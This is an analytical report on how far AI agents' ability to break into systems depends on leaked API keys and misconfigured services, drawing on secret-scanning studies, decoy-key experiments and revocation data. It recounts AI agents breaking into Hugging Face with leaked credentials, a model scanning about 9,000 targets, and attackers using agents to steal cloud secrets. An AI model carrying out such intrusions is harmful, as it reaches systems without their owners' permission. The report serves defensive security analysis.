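# How Much AI Agents' Attack Capability Depends on Leaked Secrets and Misconfigured Systems

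## Skill, exposure and what an agent can reach

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, taking many actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. Some agents can break into computer systems. An agent may get in by skill, such as by discovering a software flaw that nobody knew about, or because someone published a working password or left a database on the internet without one. Break-ins often involve both skill and exposure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing used leaked user credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

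The model at the core of an agent only produces text. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) calls the software around it a scaffold. The scaffold passes the model outside information and turns its text into actions, such as running a program or opening a web page. The results go back to the model, which chooses the next action. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) contrasts chatbots, which can do harm when a person acts on their output, say by running malicious code they wrote, with agents, which can attack a website directly. The loop matters a good deal for break-ins because an agent learns at once whether an attempt worked and can keep trying for as long as someone pays for the computing.

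### Secrets and how they become public

Computer services mostly use secrets to control which requests they carry out. In SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026), McDaniel, of GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, broadly defines a secret as anything that can be written as plain text and that grants access when used. This includes passwords, private keys, access tokens and API keys. An API key is a string of characters that one program sends to another to show that it may use the other's service. The service usually doesn't check who is sending the key, so a stranger with a copy has the same rights as the owner.

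The rights an exposed key grants vary enormously. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a study of keys on public websites, concentrated on the kinds that could do the most damage: keys that control a company's cloud servers, give access to its payments, connect to its software development, or open its messaging and AI services. Other keys are harmless when exposed because their makers designed them for public use. A count of exposed keys that includes both kinds will overstate the danger.

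Most leaks begin with convenience. Many developers ignore security guidelines and write keys into source code or configuration files (which hold a program's settings) because it is an easy way to make the program work. If they then commit that code to a public repository, a shared project that anyone can read, the key becomes public too. Web pages can also leak keys, though less obviously. A modern site sends program code to each visitor's browser, and the automated process that assembles this code can include a key that was never in a public repository. Anyone who copies a large part of the web into a public dataset also copies the keys it contains. New kinds of services add new kinds of keys, and GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* notes that AI services often enter production before protections for developers have caught up.

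Keys written into source code were a danger well before AI agents. In 2016, attackers found a key to Uber's cloud servers in code the company stored on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and used it to access the private data of 57 million users, as Demir and colleagues recount.

An owner who learns of a leak can delete the page or file that shows the secret, but copies that others have already made will still work. Revoking the secret makes the service reject every copy. Some cloud providers now disable leaked keys automatically or warn their owners. A leaked secret that the service still accepts is a live secret, and only live secrets are directly useful to an attacker.

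### Misconfigurations and software flaws

A system can also be open to attack without a leaked secret. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *misconfiguration* as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* covers a well-known ranking of web security risks, which places misconfiguration second, and gives common examples such as unchanged default passwords, cloud storage open to everyone, and services left public unnecessarily. An exposed service is a system that anyone on the internet can reach, though its owner did not intend that or did not give it a proper login.

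A misconfigured program works as designed but someone has set it up wrongly, whereas a software flaw is an error in the program itself that makes it do something its makers never intended. The owner can correct a setting in minutes without waiting for anyone, while a flaw usually needs a patch from the maker. NIST generally counts both as "vulnerabilities" but reserves the word for software flaws in one of its testing programs. Mell and Scarfone, writing for NIST, proposed a separate severity scale for configuration problems, derived from the one for flaws. Here, "vulnerability" and "flaw" always mean an error in the software.

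A known flaw is one that someone has published, usually with a patch. An unknown flaw, or zero-day, is one that only its finder knows about. Known flaws don't fit neatly under either skill or exposure, because the maker caused the error but the owner is neglectful if a patch has been out for a year and the system still lacks it. It seems best to treat them as a separate category. Ambient exposure then means all the live secrets, exposed services and misconfigurations that an attacker finds already there. In a hardened environment, the owners have removed all of these and patched the known flaws.

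### The stages of an intrusion

A break-in usually takes several steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the sequence from scouting out a target to achieving the attacker's purpose a "cyberattack chain", and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, divides it into fourteen kinds of activity. Four stages are enough here. The attacker gains entry to a system, obtains more privileges there (an administrator's rights instead of an ordinary user's), moves on to other systems (known as lateral movement), and finally does what it came for, such as stealing or destroying data. Each stage can depend on something the owner left open or something the attacker worked out.

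| Stage | Supplied by exposure | Supplied by skill |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A leaked key that still works, or a service without a password check | An unknown flaw in a public-facing program, or a deceptive message that an employee believes |
| More privileges | An ordinary account with administrator's rights that it never needed | A flaw that lets a limited account act as an administrator |
| Lateral movement | Passwords and tokens in readable files that open other machines too | A flaw in a service on a neighboring machine |
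| Goal | Data that any logged-in account can read or change | A way around the controls on the data, or around the monitoring that would notice the theft |

Official descriptions support this. CISA lists both misconfigurations and vulnerabilities as common ways to gain privileges. For lateral movement, MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalog of attack techniques, lists both exploiting programming errors and logging in with valid accounts, and notes that legitimate credentials may be stealthier. An intruder who logs in looks much like an employee doing the same. For industrial control systems, MITRE lists default credentials and known accounts alongside vulnerable services.

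Exposure therefore extends beyond the public internet. An attacker may use ingenuity to get into one server and then find the passwords to ten others in a plain file. McDaniel's account of "secret sprawl" covers this case because it includes any secret stored where someone other than the application itself can access it. But an intruder can also obtain credentials when nobody has been careless. A running service needs some keys to work, and an attacker who fully controls the service can often take them. Good secret management can limit what those keys give access to, but it cannot remove the need for them.

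### The question

An agent's reach is the set of systems that it could compromise in a given environment with a given budget of time, money and computing. The question is how much that reach would shrink if the owners of those systems removed the ambient exposure and everything else stayed as it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent with a week to spend could get into 40 of 1,000 companies as they stand, and into only 10 once all of them had revoked their leaked keys, closed their exposed services and corrected their settings. Three quarters of its reach would then depend on exposure. (A formal measure has to deal with complications that this sum ignores.)

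Measuring how much an agent depends on leaked secrets and misconfigured systems requires comparing what it can reach with them and without them, but the log of a single attack shows only one of these cases. An agent that finds a working key will probably use it because that is the easiest way in, even if it could have broken in another way. Someone reading the log could then overestimate how much the agent depended on the key. They could also underestimate its dependence when an attack consists mostly of skilled exploitation, because one leaked token may be the only step for which the agent had no substitute, and revoking it would have stopped the attack.

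Whether agents are dangerous is a separate question, since an agent that could only try leaked keys would still be very dangerous in a world full of them. Researchers distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. Reach is part of capability. It assumes that the agent tries, whether because a criminal told it to, because it is being tested, or because it has gone off course by itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for assessing both capability and propensity, since the likelihood of harm depends on whether a system uses the dangerous abilities it has. The two need not rise or fall together. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models use dangerous tools under pressure, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety in this sense.

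Even so, the usual notion of capability doesn't quite fit here. For Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at something if it tried, "barring unfavorable background conditions", and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a similar definition from the philosophical literature. Background conditions matter little when the task is to solve an equation, but a break-in depends heavily on them. If an agent gets into a hospital's network because the administrator never changed the factory password, one could argue either way about whether it is capable of breaking into hospitals. Describing what the agent can reach avoids this dispute, because the description explicitly includes the environment, and one can then ask what happens when the environment changes.

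### Why the two causes are hard to separate

An exposed secret is useless to an attacker who cannot find it, recognize it and work out what it opens. Demir and colleagues faced this difficulty while working on the defenders' side. Many strings on the web that look like keys are something else, such as session identifiers, and many genuine keys no longer work because their owners have revoked or replaced them. Some credentials have two parts that only work together. The researchers counted a key as valid only after the service behind it confirmed that it worked. An attacker has to do the same sorting and then understand an unfamiliar company's systems well enough to see why a particular key is valuable.

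What an agent can reach also depends on its persistence. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), one model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it found a company that it could enter with basic techniques. This reflects both exposure, because the company's defenses were weak, and ability, because few human intruders would have had the patience to search for that long.

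Combining the steps of an attack is harder still. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed the ways agents then failed in long attacks: they issued irrelevant commands, lost track of their progress, and could not recover from simple errors. It did not list a shortage of easy ways into systems. Agents have since become much better at long attacks. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* described the techniques used in the Hugging Face intrusion as "mundane", but not the agent's autonomy.

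An agent's reach depends on skill and exposure together, much as a field's area depends on its length and width. No share of that reach can be credited to skill alone, but testers can reduce the exposure and measure how much reach is left. A better agent gets more out of the same leaked keys and bad settings, so the amount of reach it would lose without them can grow even while the exposure stays constant. Any such measurement therefore holds for a particular agent in a particular environment, and it may go out of date when either changes.

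The remedy depends on whether the danger comes mainly from exposure or from skill. Owners can reduce exposure by revoking leaked keys, giving each account only the rights it needs, and closing off systems that should not be open. These measures work against any attacker, human or machine. Restricting the best models, however, gives little protection against exposure, because a leaked key gives a mediocre model the same access as the best one. Where the danger comes from skill, the owners' measures can limit the damage but cannot remove the cause, since no owner can patch a flaw that only the attacker knows. Defenders have to find such flaws first or keep the most capable models away from attackers. Keeping those models from attackers would only delay the danger if OpenAI was right in August 2026 to expect that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be able to do what its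 own had done.

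## Secrets leaked on public GitHub and how long they keep working

Public GitHub is the best-measured source of ambient exposure because companies that sell secret detection have scanned it for years. How much an attacker can take from it depends on how many working secrets people publish and how long those secrets keep working. Their lifetime matters at least as much as their number, but researchers know less about it.

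### Counting the leaks

GitGuardian scans new commits (saved sets of changes to a project) as they appear on public GitHub, where there were 1.94 billion in 2025. "Specific" secrets belong to a known service, and GitGuardian's software recognizes them by their format, such as fixed opening characters or a built-in checksum. "Generic" secrets, such as passwords and private keys, have no standard format, so the software uses the context to classify a string as a credential, and a machine-learning filter discards strings that only look like one. Specific secrets made up 55.4% of the secrets detected in 2025, a majority for the first time.

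Using this method, GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later*, which covered the company's previous report, gave 23.8 million for 2024. Compared with that count, the rise would be only 20%. GitGuardian has since improved its filter and reprocessed its data back to 2021, which cut the 2024 count to about 21 million. The 34% figure is better because it applies the same filter to every year, but a correction of about a tenth gives some idea of how much these counts depend on the software.

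Public commits grew even faster, by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. The record total mostly reflects more people writing more code. According to GitGuardian, 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year.

GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it benefits from alarming totals, but its counting rules are fairly conservative. It says it would rather miss doubtful cases than include them, and it excludes repositories with abnormally high leak rates.

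About 1.28 million of the new secrets were for AI services, 81% more than in 2024. An attacker who steals one of these keys can run AI models at the owner's expense. Some of the rise may reflect better detection, because GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many for AI services, and so recognized keys that it might earlier have classed as generic. But new services clearly bring new leaks, since GitGuardian found 113,000 new keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, in 2025.

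AI also writes a growing share of the code. GitGuardian found that 3.2% of commits naming Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. From April, the Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines as the others, so the rate per line was probably similar for much of the year. Their monthly rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to the human baseline of 13 by December. The 3.2% average for the year is higher than the August peak, so the two figures must have been counted differently. Claude Code's commits accounted for 0.9% of all leaks, or roughly 260,000 secrets, which is too few to explain much of the total's growth of more than seven million. Other coding assistants will have contributed too, but GitGuardian gives no comparable rate for them.

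### How many of the leaked secrets work

GitGuardian doesn't say what share of the 28.65 million were live. It did test some smaller collections:

| Where GitGuardian found the secrets | Number | Share still working when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Public configuration files that connect AI models to outside tools | 24,008 | 8.8% |
| Companies' own code servers, left open to the internet | 57,000 | 12% |
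| Companies' own stores of packaged software, left open to the internet | 23,000 | 15% |
| Machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, a malicious program that harvested secrets | 33,185 | at least 11% |

The share of leaked secrets that still work varies a good deal by type. According to a GitGuardian summary in Security Boulevard's *BlackAlps 2025*, nearly 2,000 credentials for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers, leaked on GitHub in early 2026, and 28% were valid when they leaked.

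GitGuardian also says that secrets on the open code servers and software stores were three to four times as likely to be valid, apparently compared with those on public GitHub. That would mean roughly 3 to 5% of the secrets on public GitHub are valid. This estimate is weak because elsewhere the report applies the factor to how often secrets leak, not how often they work. Many issuers also offer no way to check a credential, so 46% of the secrets that GitGuardian rates as critical for its customers can't be tested.

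Truffle Security, another company that sells secret detection, scanned 224 million public repositories for *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026). It used a snapshot of GitHub that was assembled for training AI models and closed in August 2025. In late July 2026 the company tried each candidate credential with the service that had issued it, and 543,699 still worked. Half of these had been public for more than 784 days, a tenth for more than 6.3 years, and the oldest dated from 2009. These ages are probably underestimates, because Truffle Security dated each leak by the last change to the file, which may have come long after the secret was added.

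The count is a minimum for other reasons too. The snapshot holds only the latest version of each project's main branch, so it misses secrets that remain only in the project's history. It also misses everything that leaked after August 2025. However, the total includes 33,343 Google keys in a format used both for paid AI models and for maps on web pages, where the key is meant to be public. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets are inherently low-impact, for instance because they open only a test system.

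GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal company repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. Companies that hire a secret-detection firm may not be typical, but GitGuardian plausibly suggests that developers take less care when they think no outsider will read the code. Attackers who are already inside a company's network can use these secrets to reach other systems (lateral movement). They can do the same with passwords that employees paste into chat and support tickets, which account for another 28% of the incidents. The table shows about one working secret for every two infected machines.

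### How long a leaked secret lives

When GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026.

Suppose the surviving secrets stop working at a constant rate. If 64% still work after four years, the share that survives each year is the fourth root of 0.64, or about 0.89, so about 11% of the remaining secrets stop working each year. In continuous form, the share still working after *t* years is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to 0.64 at *t* = 4 gives λ ≈ 0.11 per year and a mean lifetime of 1/λ, or about nine years.

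GitGuardian's figures for later years show that the rate isn't constant. The table below assumes that the company found the secrets evenly through each year, so those from 2022 were on average three and a half years old when it retested them. This is why the last row gives slightly less than nine years.

| Year found | Still valid in January 2026 | Average age | Mean life that a constant rate would imply |
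|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 77% | 0.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 2024 | 70% | 1.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 2023 | 66% | 2.5 years | 6.0 years |
| 2022 | 64% | 3.5 years | 7.8 years |

The last column rises steeply, whereas a constant revocation rate would give the same number in every row. This means that most owners who revoke a secret do so early. In *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, Leon followed 10,000 live secrets from public GitHub in the autumn of 2023 and checked them every day. After 31 days 74% still worked, and most of the revocations had come in the first three days. The study lasted only a month, so it can't support the "never" in its title. GitGuardian found that 66% of secrets from the same year still worked two to three years later. The samples differ, but together they suggest that about a quarter of live secrets stop working within weeks and that most of the rest keep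 working for years.

A mean lifetime of nine years therefore doesn't describe either the secrets that stop working quickly or the ones that keep working much longer. It also extrapolates well beyond the four years that anyone has observed. Between the last two retests, the secrets from 2022 were still failing at a rate of about 8% a year, and some of them probably failed for reasons unrelated to the leak, such as the owner closing the account.

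Owners leave leaked secrets working partly because replacing them is awkward. The same key may sit in several programs, and revoking it breaks all of them until someone updates each one. Many owners also misunderstand how to fix a leak. In the autumn of 2025 Truffle Security found 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, two rivals of GitHub, and notified users and the services concerned. Its report *Leaked and Still Live* says that 80.9% still worked six months later and that 63.7% of developers had not tried to fix the leak. Among those who had tried, the most common mistake was to overwrite the file, which leaves the old version in the project's history. Leon had found the same problem on GitHub, where more than half of the keys that developers took down still worked.

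Even a security agency can be slow to revoke leaked credentials. In May 2026 GitGuardian found a public repository full of passwords and cloud keys belonging to CISA. It had been public since November 2025, and some of the credentials still worked. Truffle Security reported that an administrator's leaked token kept working for two days after the journalist Brian Krebs wrote about the leak.

A short summary of *State of Secret Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report under Truffle Security's name, gives a far shorter lifetime, with a median of 13 days to revocation across more than a billion commits in public and private repositories. The summary is on an obscure subdomain, in a list of one-line entries that looks like placeholder text. It explains no method, and the company's main site does not appear to carry the report. The number deserves little weight until Truffle Security confirms it.

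Even if the 13-day median is genuine, it cannot describe the same population as GitGuardian's retest. It means that half of the secrets stop working within two weeks, whereas 64% of GitGuardian's still worked after about four years. The median might cover only secrets that somebody revoked. In Leon's data, counting only the quarter of keys that owners revoked within the month would make leaked keys appear to last a few days. The private repositories could also lower the median if they belong to companies whose security staff receive an alert for every leak.

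### From lifetime to stock

The number of live secrets that an attacker could find at a given moment equals the number of live secrets leaked each year times their mean lifetime in years. This is exact only when both the leak rate and the mean lifetime have been steady for a long time.

If people leak 100,000 working secrets a year and each keeps working for nine years on average, the number still working levels off at 900,000. If the median lifetime is instead 13 days, and secrets stop working at a constant rate, the average is about 19 days and the number levels off at about 5,000. Truffle Security's scan makes the shorter lifetime very hard to believe for public GitHub. With an average lifetime of 19 days, people would have to publish more than ten million working secrets a year to sustain the 543,699 in the scan. That is over a third of everything GitGuardian detects. Hardly any of the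 working secrets would be at least two years old, but half of those in the scan were.

Leaks have grown every year, so the steady-state formula only approximates the number of secrets that still work. Adding up each year's leaks separately gives a better estimate. GitGuardian counted about 14 million new secrets in 2022, 18 million in 2023, 21 million in 2024 and 29 million in 2025. If 3 to 5% of them worked when they leaked, and those kept working at the rates in the table above, between 1.7 and 2.9 million still worked in January 2026. The share that worked when leaked is the least certain part of this estimate. Truffle Security's lower count covers less of the code, so the true number is probably between half a million and three million.

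Most of the evidence that developers have recently become more careless with secrets disappears after adjusting for how long the secrets keep working. Truffle Security found 9.54 live credentials per million files last changed in 2022 and 11.62 per million for 2025, and it concludes that the rate keeps climbing. But the older secrets have had more time to stop working. Dividing each figure by the share of that year's secrets that GitGuardian found still working gives 14.9 per million for 2022 and 15.1 for 2025, which is almost no increase. The two companies' samples may not match closely enough for this correction to be precise. The total number of working leaked secrets still grows, because people write more code every year and few of the old keys stop working.

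When leaked secrets keep working this long, preventing new leaks reduces the number of working ones only slowly. If that number is steady and secrets last nine years on average, halving the rate of new leaks would reduce it by only about 5% after a year. Revoking the secrets that are already public would reduce it immediately.

### How quickly strangers try a leaked key

Researchers study how attackers respond to leaked keys by publishing decoys, which report every attempt to use them but give access to nothing of value. Nearly all of these experiments use keys for Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS). ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) lists examples going back to 2020 and calls them a genre of their own.

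In an early experiment, reported in Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, an attacker sent more than 1,000 requests to start expensive servers within a minute of the leak, and most of the attacks came in the first hour. But serious abuse can begin long after a key is discovered. In a 2024 experiment by the security company Permiso, strangers tried the key within minutes, SC Media reported, but large-scale use of the AI models it gave access to began only about 40 days later.

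Four newer experiments timed different things. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* (early 2025) leaked working keys on GitHub, a text-sharing site and a discussion forum. Truffle Security's 2026 study put decoys in public repositories on three code-hosting sites. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) put keys in 75 private repositories and made each one public for a set period, from 60 seconds to 12 hours. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) studied decoys on a deliberately exposed AI server, rather than on GitHub, over five days in May.

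| Experiment | Where the keys were | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entro Labs, early 2025 | GitHub, a text-sharing site, a forum | First attempt after 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest |
| Truffle Security, spring 2026 | GitHub | 43 uses in the first hour |
| | GitLab | 2 uses in the first hour |
| | Bitbucket | No use in 48 hours |
| CyberDesserts, May 2026 | An exposed AI server | Attackers tested most of the keys they took in under 90 seconds |
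| Codatus, June 2026 | Private repositories that became public | Nobody noticed for the first 6 minutes |

These times are not comparable enough to show a trend. The 90-second figure measures how soon attackers tested keys they had harvested from a server, not how soon somebody noticed a new file on GitHub. Truffle Security seems to have used only one repository on each site, and it points out that some scanners recognize decoys and leave them alone. Not everyone who tries a leaked key is an attacker, either. When SANS Internet Storm Center posted decoy keys on GitHub, attempts came within minutes, but almost all of them came from a single company. AWS keys are also among the secrets that strangers watch for most closely, so these times may not apply to a database password.

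None of the results shows AI agents speeding up the discovery of leaked keys. The fastest discovery on GitHub took one minute, in an experiment that predates today's agents. Watching for new keys takes no judgment, so a simple script can already do it about as fast as an attacker would need.

### Automatic revocation

People can be too slow to stop a script that exploits a leak in five minutes, but software can respond in time, and GitHub has several automatic defenses. Since February 2024, it has by default blocked uploads that contain a secret it recognizes from reaching public repositories, unless the developer overrides the block. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which recognized credentials reach public code. But of the 543,699 live credentials it found, 51.8% are of kinds that the default settings let through, such as database connection addresses that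 include passwords, and 199,843 appeared after the block became the default.

When secrets do get through, GitHub's partner program forwards a leaked token to the company that issued it, but GitHub doesn't require the company to revoke it. Demir and colleagues note that Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure disable leaked keys, notify the owners, or do both. In Comparitech's experiment, Amazon automatically suspended the account as soon as the abuse began. Truffle Security found that AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on GitLab or Bitbucket, and it credits the partner program. Yet one of the oldest credentials in its scan is an AWS key in a file last changed in November 2009. The program also doesn't cover keys that a company publishes on its own website.

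Contacting the issuer of a leaked secret seems to work much better than contacting its owner. GitGuardian sent developers 2.5 million warning emails in 2025, but most of the secrets it finds still work when the year ends. In a joint study with Google, it matched leaked private keys to the certificates that prove a website's identity and sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations. Fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then contacted the authorities that had issued the certificates, and the authorities revoked all of them.

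Revocation can also be fast. Truffle Security built a demonstration that scans each upload to GitHub and immediately cancels any working GitHub token it finds. It took 12 seconds, less than the fastest time in the decoy experiments. Automatic revocation works only where the issuer lets software revoke a secret, and it assumes that the owner would rather have a broken program than an exposed key.

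### Whether agents now outpace revocation

*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (Help Net Security, December 2026) claims that AI agents hunt leaked secrets faster than teams can revoke them, and argues that the time between a leak and its first abuse has changed. The article is a sponsored piece by McDaniel of GitGuardian, which has an interest in selling faster revocation.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used an AI framework to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in. Agents then acted inside the compromised organizations. In one case, the attackers stole data from a cloud store of secrets five minutes after the search began. The article doesn't report how long the leaked secret had been public, so the case cannot show that the time from leak to abuse has fallen.

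*ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли* (Antipov, 2026) also describes a laboratory test in which GitGuardian researchers planted nine fake secrets in an imitation repository and gave an agent no special tool for finding them. They ran the agent 15 times, using five different instructions. In nine runs it began to search after 6 to 13 seconds, and each time it found eight of the nine secrets, including one that the developer had supposedly deleted straight after publishing it. Even a general request to assess the repository's security could prompt a search. The agent never used any of the secrets, because of restrictions on the underlying model. The test shows that an agent can find secrets in one small project without being told how, but searching hundreds of millions of projects for a useful secret is a much bigger task.

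Before AI agents arrived, scripts were already trying newly leaked AWS keys within minutes, while most owners took years to revoke them or did nothing. Agents could hardly widen that gap by being faster, and no published experiment has compared their speed with that of scripts on the same leaked keys.

AI agents may matter more for secrets that leaked years ago than for recent ones. A script can confirm that a key works, but deciding whether it opens anything valuable, and what to do next, used to take a person's time. In Microsoft's case, according to McDaniel, the agent's first requests to the store failed because they used the wrong version of its interface, and the agent corrected them within about 28 seconds. If that kind of judgment comes to take little human time, attackers can follow up keys that nobody previously thought worth the effort, including some of the half million or more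 that have been public and working for years.

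## Working API keys in web pages and public datasets

Scans of public code miss many of the keys that companies publish on their own websites. Demir and colleagues searched about 10 million websites for such keys, examining each page after a browser had run its scripts. Of the keys they found in scripts, 62% were in files that an automated build process had produced.

### From two million candidates to 1,748 keys

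The researchers searched for strings in the key formats of 14 services, including cloud providers, payment companies, messaging services and OpenAI. They found about two million candidates and tested them by sending the services harmless requests, recording only whether the service accepted each key. Of these, 1,748 worked, fewer than one in a thousand.

GitHub accounts for most of the drop from candidates to working keys. About 1.9 million candidates looked like GitHub tokens, presumably because many other strings on the web have the same format, but only 119 worked. The other 13 services had far fewer candidates but supplied 1,629 working keys. GitHub tokens were therefore 7% of the working keys, though the unverified count would have made them look like by far the biggest problem.

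Counting the places where a key appears can be just as misleading. The 1,748 keys were on 9,804 websites, but many of those sites load the same script from one outside company. A single key in that script accounts for 3,752 of the exposures, so revoking it would fix all 3,752. Tech.co's *Amazon and MailChimp Login Details Found in AI Training Data* describes a 2025 scan of a web archive by Truffle Security. The scan found 11,908 live secrets on 2.76 million pages, an average of more than 200 pages per secret, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

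Truffle Security found almost seven times as many working secrets as Demir and colleagues did, but the two totals measure different things. Truffle Security counted many more kinds of key, including some that don't give access to anything sensitive. It also scanned archived pages without running their scripts, so it would have missed many of the keys that appear only when a browser runs them.

Demir and colleagues call their total a lower bound. They covered 14 services, while GitHub's upload filter recognizes tokens from more than 180, according to Truffle Security. Their software also recognizes only a few ways of encoding a key. One developer who replied to the researchers had scrambled the keys on a site so that scanners would not flag them.

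In August 2026, Manchester Airports Group, which runs three English airports, told customers that someone had stolen their data that summer. The attackers claimed to have taken nearly 8.7 million customer profiles using keys in the public code of all three airports' websites (Muncaster, 2026, *FulcrumSec Claims Responsibility for Manchester Airport Group Breach*). The company had not said how they got in, but Helme (2026), in *No Hacking Required*, independently confirmed that the three keys had been public and unchanged for more than four years. Stealing data with keys like these doesn't require a software flaw or an AI agent. This search could not have found the airports' keys because they opened a marketing service that is not among the 14 it covered.

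### Removal without revocation

Demir and colleagues traced their verified keys through nine snapshots of the web to measure how long keys stay on websites. The keys stayed up for 12 months on average and 60 months at most. About 10% disappeared in the first month. If that rate had continued, the average would have been between nine and ten months, so removal seems to slow only a little over time. The standard deviation of 14 months is larger than the average, so some keys stay up far longer than most.

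These figures aren't directly comparable with GitGuardian's retest, in which most secrets leaked on GitHub still worked after several years, because Demir and colleagues measured how long a page shows a key, not how long the key works. Their average also has errors in both directions. It leaves out keys that owners had revoked before the study, which probably raises the average because those keys were likely up for less time. It also omits any time that keys stayed up after the study ended, which lowers the average.

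The researchers then sent 9,746 emails to warn the owners. Of these, 58% bounced, but 71% of the websites they tried to notify received at least one. They checked daily which keys the sites still showed and which still worked.

| | Before the emails | Day 14 | Day 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys still visible on the websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

The second row starts lower probably because three services blocked the researchers' tests.

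Within two weeks, the owners had removed half of the keys from the websites, but only about a quarter had stopped working. On day 14, more keys worked than were visible, so at least 159 had been removed but could still give a stranger access.

Demir and colleagues suggest several reasons why owners remove leaked keys without revoking them. Some owners may think removal is enough, others may find revocation too disruptive, and a few of the keys may be harmless or no longer in use. More than half of the AWS keys stopped working within the two weeks, but only one key did for the messaging service Telegram and one for the link shortener Bitly. Amazon's own detection of leaked keys may explain some of that difference.

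The number of visible keys rose again after day 14, which the researchers attribute to accidental re-exposure. A company that rebuilds its site from the same faulty settings will publish the same key again. By day 172 the websites showed 1,019 keys. Without the emails, only about 775 would have been left at the usual removal rate of about 10% a month. The warnings clearly made owners act sooner, but it is doubtful that they reduced the number of visible keys for long. Revoking keys had a more lasting effect, and the number of working keys fell by 44% overall. The study had no comparison group of unwarned owners, so it can't show how many of those keys would have stopped working anyway.

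Of the 53 owners who acknowledged the problem, 39 were unaware of it until the email came. About 14 replies said that the company had known about the exposure, and some owners defended it by saying that the key was public or could only read data. Several of these owners were wrong about what their keys allowed. A developer of firmware that many manufacturers use in radio-controlled devices first told the researchers that the exposed token could only read public projects. It actually gave full control of the project, so an attacker could have altered the software that goes into drones and toys. The developer revoked the token after checking.

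### Keys copied into public datasets

Hugging Face hosts most of the open datasets used for training AI models. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports that Truffle Security's scan of all the site's public datasets found 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 of them. The company checked the credentials with the services that issued them. About 145,000 of the roughly 815,000 dataset repositories did not finish scanning cleanly, so the true number is probably higher. OpenAI's test agents found tokens in a public dataset during the Hugging Face intrusion.

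Very few of these keys belong to the people who published the datasets. Of the working Hugging Face tokens that Truffle Security could trace, about 700 came from material copied from elsewhere and 63 were the publisher's own. Every cloud or database credential it could trace belonged to someone else. The keys usually leaked first in a code repository, web page or chatbot conversation that later became part of a dataset.

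The keys then spread to other datasets, because people build new datasets out of old ones. Of the live secrets, 44% were in more than one dataset, and 19,380 were in at least ten. One key for a blockchain service, pasted into a ChatGPT conversation, ended up in 1,131 datasets. Ayrey writes that revoking this key at the source does nothing about the other copies, but later calls a copy of a revoked key a harmless string.

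This makes it harder to warn the right person. Hugging Face scans uploads and emails the uploader when it finds a working secret, but someone who uploads a large collection of public code can't revoke someone else's database password. Hugging Face automatically revokes its own tokens when they appear in its Enterprise customers' public repositories. Only the owner or the issuing service can revoke most other keys.

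The 221,303 keys in the datasets outnumber the 1,748 on websites by more than a hundred to one, mostly because of how many kinds of key each team looked for. The gap is much smaller for keys of the same kind. Truffle Security found 349 live GitHub tokens in the datasets, about three times as many as Demir and colleagues found on websites, and at most about five times as many OpenAI keys. The kinds of key that Ayrey discusses in detail add up to about 39,000, less than a fifth of the dataset total, and it is hard to know how useful the rest would be to an attacker.

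The dataset total also cannot be added to the 543,699 live credentials that Truffle Security later found in a snapshot of GitHub. The Hugging Face datasets include other versions of that same collection of code, so many keys will be in both counts. The company's figures for AWS keys in Hugging Face datasets also differ. Ayrey reports 3,343 that passed an identity check, while a later company article gives 8,482, perhaps because it includes every key that had worked when the company first found it.

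*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examines the applications that people run on Hugging Face, not the datasets, and reports that they use 253,755 secrets. That figure is not a count of leaks, since applications normally use secrets and the site has a proper place to store them. The study found 357 different leaked tokens in packaged copies of these applications.

Ayrey also estimates that thieves could use the live OpenAI and Anthropic keys to steal at least $920,000 worth of computing a year. The estimate assumes that a thief spends $100 a month on each key, the default limit for a new paying account. Some accounts have far higher limits. But thieves might not reach the limit on many accounts, because the owner would notice or have no money in the account, so the real loss could easily be smaller.

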